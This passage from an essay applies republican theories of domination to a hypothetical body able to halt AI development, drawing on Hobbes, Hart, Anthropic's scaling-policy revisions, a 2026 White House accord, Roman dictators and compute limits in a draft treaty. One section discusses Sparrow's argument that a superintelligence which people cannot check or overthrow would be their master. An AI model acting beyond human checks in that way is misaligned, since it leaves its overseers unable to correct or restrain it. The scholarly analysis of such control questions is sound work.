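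Locked rules raise a different difficulty for Kolodny's account. Once the mechanism is in place, no official decides which projects to stop, and software is not a human being who could rank above anyone. The developers would have no superior in this respect even if the rules were foolish. Kolodny could still object to rules that expressed contempt. In his 2025 replies, he imagines a law that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on black people, although both punishments deter equally well. The law gives nobody power over anybody else, but he thinks it still makes an objectionable distinction in status. Similarly, locked rules might describe one country's scientists as untrustworthy and require extra paperwork from them, for no reason to do with safety. Those scientists could complain about their standing even if the paperwork never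 delayed a project.

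## Can the actor bind itself?

If an actor that could halt AI development wanted to stop dominating people, it could act without waiting for a tribunal or a worldwide electorate. It could publish rules and resolve to keep them, or it could build a mechanism that left it no choice. On a lenient reading of Kolodny's view, publishing rules and resolving to keep them might be enough if the staff were conscientious. But republican theorists have always thought that people remain dominated even when their master resolves to treat them well.

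### Rules that the actor can lift

Pettit and Lovett disagree about a great deal, but Lovett's 2010 book and Pettit's *On the People's Terms* both hold that a powerful agent does not reduce its domination of others by choosing to hold back. A constraint the agent can lift at will leaves its options unchanged. Suppose the actor's council resolves never to stop a model below a certain size, and a minister then asks it to stop a smaller one. If the council wants to stop the project, the resolution won't prevent it, because the same people can repeal the resolution with one more vote.

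Firmer resolve does not change this, as the case of the virtuous despot showed. Pettit thinks virtue cannot be hard-wired, because rulers who could not act otherwise would be "involuntary do-gooders". As long as the actor keeps the rules by choice, it can choose to break them.

Pettit makes only an apparent exception for states when he says that a legitimate state must entrench its citizens' basic liberties against its own capacity to interfere with them at will. He has in mind a state with divided powers and a watchful people, where a parliament that votes for a bill of rights cannot repeal it alone. Such a state binds itself only in the loose sense that some parts of it, together with its citizens, restrain the others.

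### Can a lawmaker limit itself?

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument against self-binding in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651). A sovereign who can make and repeal laws can repeal any law that troubles him, so that law never bound him: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". Hobbes concluded that the sovereign is above the law, and he approved of this. A republican can accept the argument and conclude that such a sovereign is his subjects' master.

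The word "only" leaves room for promises. If the halting actor promises developers that it will keep its rules, it is bound to them, and only they can release it. In this respect a promise differs morally from a private resolution. But Hobbes also held that covenants without the sword are "but words", and republicans can agree with him on this too. The duty to keep a promise gives the actor a reason to behave well, but it can't stop the actor from ignoring that reason.

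The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had a better answer in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hobbes pictured a lawmaker as a person giving orders, who could be limited only by giving orders to himself. Hart pointed out that rules determine who counts as a lawmaker and what counts as making a law. If the law requires two witnesses to a will, someone who signs one alone has failed to make a will, but he has not disobeyed anybody. Likewise, if a constitution requires a two-thirds majority for amendments, a 51 per cent vote in parliament does not amend it. Hart called such a limit a disability, as opposed to a duty, and it can exist even if the lawmaker has no superior.

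Suppose the halting actor's charter requires three-quarters of the council and a year's notice for any change to the size limit. If a bare majority votes to lower the limit tomorrow, then on Hart's account the limit stays where it was. This answers Hobbes, but only if other people treat the vote as invalid. Hart thought that whether a parliament can bind later parliaments depends on what courts and officials accept as the ultimate test of valid law. Here, the engineers who run the shutdown system would have to refuse the majority's order. If the council can replace them with others who will obey, the charter does not bind the council. If the engineers would reliably refuse, they constrain the council, but the two groups can still do whatever they agree on.

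The usual image of self-binding is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without steering his ship onto their rocks. He had his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax, so even his self-binding depended on a crew that would ignore his orders. The social theorist Jon Elster took Ulysses as the model of rational self-restraint in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and saw constitutions in a similar light. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely withdrew the comparison, because constitutions usually bind other people. Their framers bind later generations, or a faction that controls the convention binds rivals it expects to lose to.

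Elster's point applies to the halting actor's rulebook, which would mostly bind its staff. Pettit thinks that officials do not interfere voluntarily if they would lose their jobs by refusing to apply a rule, and Blunt thinks the same of his admissions officer. On this view, a state can dominate its people even if none of its officials does. A strict rulebook could usefully protect a laboratory from an inspector with a grudge, but the laboratory would remain at the mercy of the council that employs the inspector.

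### Promises, prices and missing options

An actor that wants others to rely on its word can make a plain promise, which leaves all its options open but adds a moral reason to take one of them. It can also attach a penalty to breaking the promise, which still leaves all its options open. Or it can remove an option, so that it could not break its word even if it wanted to.

The penalty for breaking a promise matters in both republican theories. Pettit says that an agent can interfere voluntarily only if neither interfering nor refraining is significantly difficult or costly, so a heavy enough penalty would take away the actor's power to interfere at will. On Lovett's later view, the penalty would make the actor's threat easier to ignore.

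Suppose the actor deposits $10 billion, which it will forfeit if it ever stops a project outside its published conditions. The deposit would deter it from accepting $50 million from a company to shut down a rival, but a government that offered $15 billion to cripple another country's AI industry might still succeed. Developers would therefore be well protected against petty abuse but poorly protected when the stakes are highest. An actor whose protection nearly everyone needs could also raise $10 billion without much trouble.

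A deposit binds the actor only if someone else holds it. If the money sits in the actor's own treasury, the actor forfeits it to itself. If a bank holds the money and decides whether the actor has broken its rules, the actor can lose it, but the bank has become an outside enforcer. Reputation, too, binds the actor only if others can impose a loss. A company that breaks its word may lose customers to competitors, but those who depend on the halting actor have no competitor to turn to, so they would need it just as much even if they trusted it less.

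Pettit and Lovett, then, reject a constraint that the powerful agent can lift, but they have no reason to reject one merely because the agent set it up. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, and the knots held because he could not undo them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A recent case shows how an actor can change its own published rule when it has reasons to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is not a halting actor, since it can stop only its own projects. But in September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out conditions under which it would stop them.

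Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The policy listed capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training obtain and use biological weapons, and the safeguards that each would require. If a model needed the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3 and Anthropic could not supply them immediately, it would take interim measures. It would also monitor any new model during training, and if that model was at least as capable, it promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, likewise describes the original commitment as one to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could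 not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what the company planned to do whatever its competitors did from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations "unilaterally". It kept two narrower promises to delay development. If it had a highly capable model, or was about to have one, and had clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk was contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a strong case that the risk was contained, it would delay if necessary to match their safety measures. Neither promise would apply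 if some competitors were close behind and careless.

The company's main stated reason was that total risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company also mentioned an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements at the higher levels.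 It could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

Even if these reasons are good, they are irrelevant to a republican because the company weighed them itself. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company could replace the old pledge without the agreement of anyone who had relied on it.

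There was some dispute about whether Anthropic had ever bound itself. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that it was still easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, a critic replied that the text clearly read as an unconditional policy, and that Anthropic could have written a commitment that depended on what other companies did. Both could be right, because the pledge may have been unconditional in its wording while Anthropic remained free to reword it, which is the situation Hobbes described.

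By July 8, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, the company had issued four new versions of the policy in less than five months. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, even when the policy did not require a pause, but a company with no policy has the same freedom. Later that month, Anthropic tightened the rules by letting the Trust approve the outside experts who review its risk reports.

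A halting actor would not have Anthropic's main reason for going back on its pledge, because it could stop its competitors too. But its rules would also depend on whether a model had become dangerous, and the evidence might be just as ambiguous. It would also face less pressure to keep its word. Anthropic's customers can switch to other companies and governments can regulate it, while the halting actor would have no rival and possibly no regulator. Anthropic's history shows that an actor can abandon a pledge in good faith, for reasons it finds compelling, though one case cannot show how often such pledges fail.

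### Who holds the power behind a lock?

Locked rules are meant to make such a change of mind harmless. If the actor has destroyed the only keys to the software, it can no longer release itself, so Hobbes's argument does not apply.

The lock would have to cover more than the software, however, because destroying the keys would leave the actor with other ways to use its power. Engineers who have built one shutdown system know how to build another, so the actor could leave the first alone and make a second without a lock. If the software depends on the actor for electricity and repairs, the actor could also threaten to let it fail unless a country that needs protection makes concessions.

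If the lock is complete and covers all of these, Pettit's account of agency suggests that the software itself would not be the new master. He counts even a small household robot as an agent if it scans a room and puts the furniture back in order every evening. But he thinks that to dominate someone, an agent must know what a choice is, recognise the options in it, and be able to interfere or not as it wishes. Software that compares the size of a model with a published limit can do none of this.

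Domination through software is fairly common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Yanis Varoufakis's account of warehouse and delivery workers whose "algo-bosses" assign their work, cut their paid hours and sometimes dismiss them, usually with no way to appeal. The standard republican reply is that people dominate these workers, using the algorithm as their instrument, because the employer could change it or switch it off. Once the halting actor has locked its rules, nobody has that power over it, so if anyone still dominates the developers, it must be the people who designed the lock.

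Pettit considers a similar case when he asks whether a state could avoid dominating its citizens by having no will of its own. He imagines a state directed by a robot that has no will but is designed to do whatever the citizens might wish. He doubts that it could keep the law up to date. Even if it could, he says, people would still have to decide how to set up the robot's rule and, later, whether to keep it. If they had no way of doing this, "later generations will be subject to the will of those who introduced" it.

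This is persuasive about the first generation. Locking the rules ends the actor's power only after it has used that power on everyone at once, because it can choose any size limit and any safety test when it designs the lock, and nobody can stop it. While it decides, the people affected have more reason to flatter and lobby it than they would under announced rules, because the outcome will be permanent.

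The claim about later generations is harder to square with Pettit's own definition. The designers may be dead by then, like Blunt's legislator with his automatons, and the dead have no power to interfere. Pettit could reply that the designers have still interfered. If a landowner rigs a gun to fire at trespassers and then dies, he is responsible for wounding the next trespasser. In the same way, if the software stops a developer's project in fifty years' time, the developer loses an option because of what the designers deliberately did when nothing checked them.

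But neither the trespasser nor the developer has a living master to placate. Nobody can change the terms overnight or offer to spare a friend. A lock that worked would therefore end one kind of subjection, which announced rules never do. It would also leave people with a decision that they had no part in and could not revisit. Pettit's passage gives a good reason to object to this, though "domination" may not be the best name for it. He would want people to be able to ask whether to keep the robot. That calls for rules that the actor cannot change but the people affected can, and someone would then have to control the process for changing them.

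### A lock that makes judgements

Software that only compares numbers would be easy to evade. Developers could split one large training run into several small ones, disguise it as something else, or find a method that needs far less computing power. The designers might therefore put a capable AI system in charge that could work out what developers were doing and judge how dangerous it was. That would make the lock more effective but also bring it closer to being an agent that can dominate.

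Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applied Pettit's theory to AI of this kind. He starts from Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain, have concentrated on making it friendly so that it will look after human interests. Sparrow objects that pets with kind owners are still pets, and that if a superintelligence leaves us alone only because it does not want to harm us, we are still subject to its will.

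He considers the suggestion that a friendly AI might act as an executive and not a legislature, asking people what they want and then carrying it out. He replies that for republicans, power must be "hostage to reason" in two ways. The powerful have to justify what they do in terms that people accept, and people must be able to check them when the justification fails. The ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. A friendly AI might listen to reason, but those who worry about superintelligence assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it, so people would be unable to check it.

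Sparrow then considers a kind of friendliness that resembles locked rules, in which the AI comes into existence wanting to serve humanity and never wants to change its motives. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks we would still be unfree, because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. To preserve our freedom, it would have to be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a system with them would still be an agent. He adds that fixing the AI's motives would make things worse if its idea of our interests drifted from ours.

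It is difficult to maintain the distinction between an AI that never wants to harm us and one that cannot want to. Both could harm us if they wanted to, and if that makes the first a master, it seems to make the second a master too. Sparrow's argument is more secure when it concerns abilities. A device that can only interrupt very large training runs leaves people free in everything else, whatever its motives. An AI able to outwit developers who hide their projects would need much wider powers, and only its good motives would keep it from using them for something else. So a designer who makes the device intelligent enough to resist evasion may replace the halting actor with a stronger master.

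In a reply to Sparrow, the philosopher Morgan Luck questions whether such a loss of freedom would be bad. According to *Super-AI*, a Charles Sturt University article about his work, Luck thinks it need not be if the agent that reduces our freedom gives us as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons. His reply disputes how much the charge of domination matters, without rebutting the charge itself.

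Sparrow concludes that if AI research really might lead to superintelligence, concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt it. He does not say in the paper who should halt it. If a single body did, with the sole power to stop research anywhere and only its own good intentions to restrain it, his objection to friendly AI would apply to that body too.

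## Can anyone else enforce the rules?

An actor restrained only by its own good intentions is still a master, so someone else must be able to stop it. Pettit wants the people themselves to control that check, while Lovett, in his early view, accepts any impartial body that reliably provides it. Both requirements can look impossible to meet, because by definition only the halting actor can stop an AI project, and it is unclear who could stop the halting actor.

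### Stopping AI and stopping the actor

People who cannot stop AI projects may still be able to stop the halting actor. The English Parliament was in a similar position after 1689. It commanded no soldiers, but it voted the army's pay, and the law that let officers punish mutiny usually lasted only about a year. If a king had turned the army on his subjects, Parliament could have stopped the troops' pay and let the law lapse.

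Powerful agents usually depend on other people. Ingham and Lovett note that a slave-owner's power depends on the foreman who carries out his instructions, and on the courts and officials who uphold his property rights. An actor that alone could stop AI development would also need engineers, electricity, spare parts, money and somewhere to put its machines. A country that hosted its main data centre could send in the police, even though that country could not itself find and stop a secret training run on another continent.

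Often no country or supplier could enforce the rules alone, and as in Ingham and Lovett's two-person model, each might hold back because it expected the others to. Larger groups also have free riders. Suppose the actor runs its system from ten countries, and the system would fail if any six of them expelled it. After a breach, all ten governments might want to expel it, but each would prefer that six others do so and risk the actor's retaliation.

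A tribunal could help these governments even if it had no force of its own. Ingham and Lovett describe a consumer boycott in which a campaign group coordinates the shoppers. Similarly, ten governments could agree in advance to act together whenever the tribunal ruled that the actor had broken a published rule. Clear rules would make this easier. If the actor closed a project whose model was plainly below the size limit, the governments would not have to argue about whether it had broken a rule.

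Pettit allows that checks outside the law, such as social norms or just the prospect of other people's contempt, may also be enough to keep the powerful from using certain powers against others. Shame before colleagues and neighbours might stop a member of the actor's council from closing a laboratory to settle a grudge. But it would do little to protect a foreign industry if the members' compatriots would cheer its destruction.

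### What a weak threat is worth

The halting actor will take a possible punishment seriously only if it is likely enough and severe enough. Likelihood and severity both affect the cost of interfering, which in Lovett's ignorability test determines which types of actor people still have to worry about. Ingham and Lovett treat that cost as a single number. A simple estimate is the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty, assuming that the actor cares only about the average result. All the figures below are invented.

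If the penalty for a breach is 100 and the chance of punishment is 0.9, the expected penalty is 90, so a breach tempts only an actor who would gain more than that. Such an actor would have to want something badly enough to break the rules despite almost certain punishment, like the housemate who would accept years in prison to hold someone captive. Developers could reasonably plan as if no such actor existed.

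Now suppose that the actor's dominance cuts the chance of punishment to 0.1. The penalty is still 100, so the expected penalty for a breach falls to 10. Suppose also that settling a grudge against a laboratory is worth 15 to the actor, helping a favoured company is worth 40, and extracting a trade concession from a threatened country is worth 60. Each of these benefits now exceeds the expected penalty, which none did before.

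People can no longer ignore the types who would gain between 10 and 90. These types, who are not fanatics, include a vindictive official, a government that looks after its own industry, and an ally that drives a hard bargain. Investors in a laboratory would want to know whether anyone like this sat on the council, and the laboratory's director would have reason to flatter the members in case one of them was this type.

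The actual actor might be none of these types. If it would gain only 5 from any breach, it would keep its rules in both cases and have the same record. On Lovett's later view, developers would still be much more dominated in the second case, because they and their investors would have to plan around types they could ignore in the first.

Smaller failures can combine to cut the chance that a breach is punished from 0.9 to about 0.1. Others have to notice the breach, agree to act and then succeed. If these steps are independent and each has about a 0.965 chance of happening, the overall chance is about 0.9. If the actor's dominance halves the chance at each step, the overall chance falls to an eighth of that, or about 0.11.

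Some breaches would also be harder to notice than others. A laboratory that the actor wrongly closes would know and could complain. If the actor takes a bribe to leave a dangerous project alone, the people at risk may never hear of the project, and the actor can say that it never found the project or that it judged the project safe. This is another reason to expect enforcement to protect developers better than people who rely on the actor.

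In principle, a larger penalty could make up for a smaller chance of punishment. If the chance is 0.1, the penalty would have to be 900 to bring the expected penalty back to 90. But anyone can lose only so much, and enforcers too weak to punish the actor reliably probably can't punish it nine times as severely.

Jafarov and Huseynli criticize the ignorability test for relying on probability. This arithmetic does rely on the probability that someone will punish a breach, which is the same for a kind actor and a cruel one, but not on the probability that the actual actor will want to commit one. Their criticism is stronger when we ask why people may ignore the actors who would gain more than 90, since part of the reason is surely that such actors are rare.

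### Would the actor leave anyone the means?

An actor that could stop AI everywhere might lower its chance of being punished at every step. To find hidden projects, it would have to monitor computers around the world, so it could also watch governments that were planning to expel it. If it could switch off any computer, it could switch off those that run its enforcers' power stations and armed forces. Ingham and Lovett point out that laws against price-fixing work by preventing firms from coordinating. If the actor intercepted messages between governments, it could prevent its enforcers from coordinating too.

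Enforcing the rules could also widen the gap in power between the actor and anyone who might check it. A rule that nobody may train a large model without passing a safety test applies to the enforcers' models too. If the actor exempted its own models, it could grow steadily stronger than everyone else without breaking any published rule.

Even enforcers able to stop the actor might hesitate to do so. If only the actor stands between the world and a catastrophe, cutting the power to its shutdown system would endanger everyone. The actor would know this, so it might not believe a tribunal that threatened to cut the power over one unfair closure. The threat would be more believable if the penalty fell on the people in charge and left the system running. For example, the tribunal could dismiss and prosecute the council and put a standby crew in control. But then the tribunal would decide who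 held the power to halt AI, and it could abuse that power.

Whether others could enforce the rules against the actor depends largely on how broad its tools are. If it had only a device in AI chips that could interrupt very large training runs, courts, police forces and armies outside its control would work as before. A government could arrest the actor's directors as easily as it could arrest anyone else. Others could therefore keep the ability to stop the actor, even though only the actor could stop AI development.

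But such a device would stop dangerous projects only while they needed huge numbers of these chips. If developers learned to manage with fewer, or with ordinary computers, the actor would need broader tools to keep its monopoly, and each new tool could make the actor harder to check. The people who set up the arrangement would then have to keep strengthening the enforcers, or deny the actor any tools that would make it too powerful for them to check. Denying it those tools might let some dangerous projects escape.

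### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic repeatedly gave one person exceptional power to meet a danger. Two consuls normally shared the highest office, and each could block the other. In an emergency, a consul could name a dictator to take sole command, usually at the Senate's request. The dictator had a set task, such as fighting a war, and was supposed to resign when he had finished it, or after six months at the latest. In the most famous story, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned about two weeks later. Our main source is Livy, who wrote more than four centuries afterwards, so the details are uncertain.

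Niccolò Machiavelli defended the Roman dictatorship in his *Discourses on Livy*, written around 1517. In book I, chapter 34, he answered a writer who had blamed the office for Rome's later tyranny because Julius Caesar ruled under the title of dictator. Machiavelli thought Caesar would have found another title, since power easily brings a title but a title does not bring power. He thought Rome was harmed by authority that citizens seized for themselves or held for too long. A dictator properly appointed for a short time could decide how to meet the danger without consulting anyone and could punish without appeal, but he could not abolish the Senate or change the constitution. Machiavelli added that a republic's ordinary procedures are slow, so without such an office it must either keep its laws and be ruined or break them to survive.

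In the next chapter he compared the dictators with the Decemvirs, ten men appointed in 451 BC to write laws, who became tyrants. When the Romans appointed the Decemvirs, they suspended the consuls and the tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens. Under a dictator, the consuls, the tribunes and the Senate stayed in place. They had handed over command of the war, but they could still act against the commander.

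After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictators for 120 years. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after his army had won a civil war and taken the city. Others still formally appointed him, under a law that the assembly passed, but they were hardly in a position to refuse. His task was to write laws and restore the state, with no time limit. He had many of his opponents killed, and later resigned voluntarily. Caesar also became dictator through a civil war, which he had started. His first term lasted only eleven days, but longer ones followed, and early in 44 BC he became dictator for life. A group of senators murdered him that March.

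As far as we can tell, the traditional limits worked while other Romans could act against a dictator who ignored them. A fixed end date would have helped them act together, because everyone would have known that a dictator who stayed for a seventh month was breaking the rules. By Sulla's time, many soldiers depended on their general for land and money and would follow him against the Republic. Historians disagree about how far this explains the Republic's fall. But Sulla and Caesar show that formal appointment and a set task offer little protection when nobody can disobey the person appointed.

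The six-month limit on Roman dictators could be copied by requiring the operators of a system that can stop AI development to hand it over every six months. This would restrain them more than a promise to behave well, provided that outgoing operators could not keep a copy of the keys. The Roman practice of ending the dictator's power when the emergency ended would be harder to copy, because the danger from AI may have no obvious end. The early dictators also had no permanent advantage over everyone else, because their soldiers were citizens who went home after the war.

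### The White House accord

Recent commitments by AI companies show what outside inspection adds when nobody has to impose a penalty. On September 29, 2026, US President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. None of these companies is a halting actor. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has four layers:

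1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. Outside auditors who assess the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audit reports and sees that the company corrects what they find.

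The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*), but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It also gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model (Outlook India, *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*).

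The companies later agreed to some dates. After meeting with them on December 3, the White House said each would hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, their board committees would also "aim" to meet by that date to review compliance.

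In the invented example, good auditors could raise the chance that someone notices a breach, but the accord sets the penalty at zero. Its terms therefore would not deter a company that stood to gain anything from a breach. The companies also hire the auditors, and their own directors decide what to do about the findings. An auditor that can't publish its report or stop a project can't enforce anything, however independent its judgement is.

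Companies that broke the accord could still lose customers or investors. They might also face penalties under existing law from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC has long treated broken promises about privacy as deception, and it might treat a broken safety promise the same way. Baker Botts reports that it is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Critics of the accord want more checks of this kind. The Associated Press quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, who thinks the risks will fall only with "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers.

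The US government could restrain these companies but has mostly chosen not to. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", and Congress could attach penalties, but on the day of the signing Trump promised never to stifle the technology. If a single actor had the power to halt AI development, many governments might be eager to enforce the rules against it but unable to do so.

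### How the two accounts judge enforced rules

Enforced rules are hardly better than announced rules if the outside body behind them has only a 0.1 chance of enforcing them, and neither Pettit nor Lovett would accept such an arrangement. Even if a treaty set up a tribunal, they would need to know what would happen if the actor defied the tribunal.

If the tribunal is strong enough to succeed nine times out of ten, the actor's power over developers can pass Lovett's early rule test. But the constraint has to survive any growth in the actor's strength, so the test would also require some way to keep the tribunal strong enough.

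Lovett's later view applies to the tribunal as well. Judges who can disable the world's only protection against dangerous AI could threaten to do so to demand favours, so people would have to be able to ignore the possibility that the judges were of that kind. If only the halting actor could punish the judges, the two would check each other only until they made a deal. After that, only citizens could check them, so a tribunal with no organised public behind it would be a weak safeguard, even with every legal power it needed.

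Pettit would object to the tribunal even if it never made a corrupt deal, because its judges answer to nobody outside it. He could accept enforced rules as an improvement, perhaps the best arrangement available for now. But the control he asks for would require ways to make the tribunal act against the actor when the judges don't want to.

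## Who writes, interprets and changes the rules?

Suppose a tribunal can reliably make the halting actor follow its rules, however strong the actor becomes. On Lovett's first view, nobody who can count on those rules has a master. Pettit, and Lovett today, would still ask who writes the rules, who judges whether a particular project falls under them, and who amends them when they go out of date. Outside enforcement makes these decisions matter more, because the actor has to carry them out.

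### A rule that looks like good law

One possible rule is "Nobody may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, and the halting actor will stop anyone who tries." An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. The limit is about 25 times the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, a strong model of early 2025.

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Fuller concluded that laws should be general, public, clear, consistent with one another and possible to obey. They should also apply only to future conduct, stay reasonably stable, and match what officials actually do. Pettit thinks rule-of-law constraints would curb a state's discriminatory power, and he cites Fuller for them.

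The sample rule does well on most of this. It names no company or country, anyone can read it, it covers only future training, and developers can obey it by training smaller models. A number also seems clearer than a phrase such as "dangerous AI". Whether officials apply the rule as announced depends on the tribunal, which we assume is strong. Whether the rule can stay stable depends on how fast AI changes.

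But Fuller's list doesn't address who wrote the rule or whether the rule is good. In a review of the book, Hart compared Fuller's principles to the principles of efficient poisoning, which nobody would call a morality. A limit of 10^24 operations would satisfy the list as easily as one of 10^26 and would cover far more people.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, chose the lower number. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and their draft treaty is one of the most detailed plans for halting AI development. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban further training of existing models if that training used more than 10^23 operations. By their count, developers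 had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations by the middle of 2025.

They admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they would rather set the limit too low than too high. Someone who hoped that larger models would help cure diseases might prefer the opposite mistake. Experts can estimate the risk and the benefits, but they can't settle how much risk to accept for those benefits, so whoever sets the limit decides that for everyone.

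Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members. The Council would appoint the Director-General of a technical body and could veto that body's actions. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that the two countries lead in AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Their coalition would not quite be a halting actor, because any member state could also act alone against a dangerous project, but it is close enough to show who would make the decisions.

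### Judging which cases the rule covers

Hart's example of an unclear rule was a ban on vehicles in a park. It plainly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers roller skates. A limit on operations also leaves unclear cases. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stops, and half a year later trains the same model with another 6 × 10^25. Each stage is under the limit, but together they exceed it. Another laboratory might use 10^26 operations to have an older model write training material, then half as many to train a new model on it.

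The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Writing the training material would probably not count, although it might contribute a great deal to what the new model can do. Whoever rules on such cases can greatly change what the limit covers without amending its text.

An independent tribunal can stop the actor from deciding two similar cases differently, which protects a laboratory with enemies. But the tribunal's first decision about a new kind of case also sets the rule for later ones. If the judges hold that the older model's work counts, every laboratory that trains this way will have to use less computation. In that respect the judges are writing rules, and the people affected by enforced rules have no say in choosing them.

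The draft leaves much more than this to officials' judgment. A division of its technical body interprets which research is off limits, answers questions about the boundary, and can move it. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Either can refuse or demand changes, and the draft does not limit their reasons. The Director-General can make exceptions, even above the highest limit, for self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities that he or she considers safe, unless a Council member objects. Without exceptions, the rule would stop harmless medical software, but allowing them may make a company's prospects depend on whether one official considers its work safe.

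A country that suspects another of a breach can take the matter to the Executive Council. The Council must agree unanimously to any short-notice inspection, so either of its founding members could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect these two members to watch each other with their own intelligence agencies, and the draft forbids interference with this. A country with neither a veto nor satellites would have to rely on what the two chose to tell it. A tribunal would be in a similar position if all its evidence came from the halting actor. The tribunal would need its own inspectors, or at least direct access to the actor's records, to find out whether a laboratory had exceeded the limit.

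### A limit that goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years 1.1 × 10^25 operations will train a model that takes 10^26 now. If it falls by a factor of six, 2.8 × 10^24 will be enough. A laboratory that stayed just under the original limit of 10^26 could then, without breaking any rule, build a model that would have taken about 9 × 10^26 operations when the rule came into force, or 3.6 × 10^27 at the faster rate.

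Nobody knows how fast the computation needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that it halved every 8.4 months. That is a yearly fall by a factor of about 2.7, with a margin of error from about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto one scale and found faster improvement than earlier studies, though broadly consistent with them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a factor of about six from work by Ho and others, and stresses how uncertain such figures are. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, found estimates from 3 to 60.

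| Yearly fall in computation needed | Where the figure appears | What matches 10^26 operations after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues; low end in Barnett | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | *From AGI to ASI*; high end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60 times | High end in Barnett | 2.8 × 10^22 |

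In the last case, sixteen of the specialised chips that Scher and colleagues use as their unit could do the training in about three weeks. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rule meant for a handful of giant companies would then have to cover thousands of small ones to keep its original effect.

The rule's writers could try to avoid later amendments by including a schedule, such as dividing the limit by three every year. If the true factor were six, the limit would be 4 times too high after two years and 32 times too high after five. If it were two, the limit would be more than 7 times too low after five years and would ban models by accident. Progress is also uneven. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), one design change, from an older kind of network to the transformers behind today's language models, accounts for 72 per cent of the measured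 gains (on a logarithmic scale). It also found much smaller gains at small scales of training. A schedule would miss the next such jump. The limit could follow the measured rate instead, but then whoever measured it would in effect set the limit.

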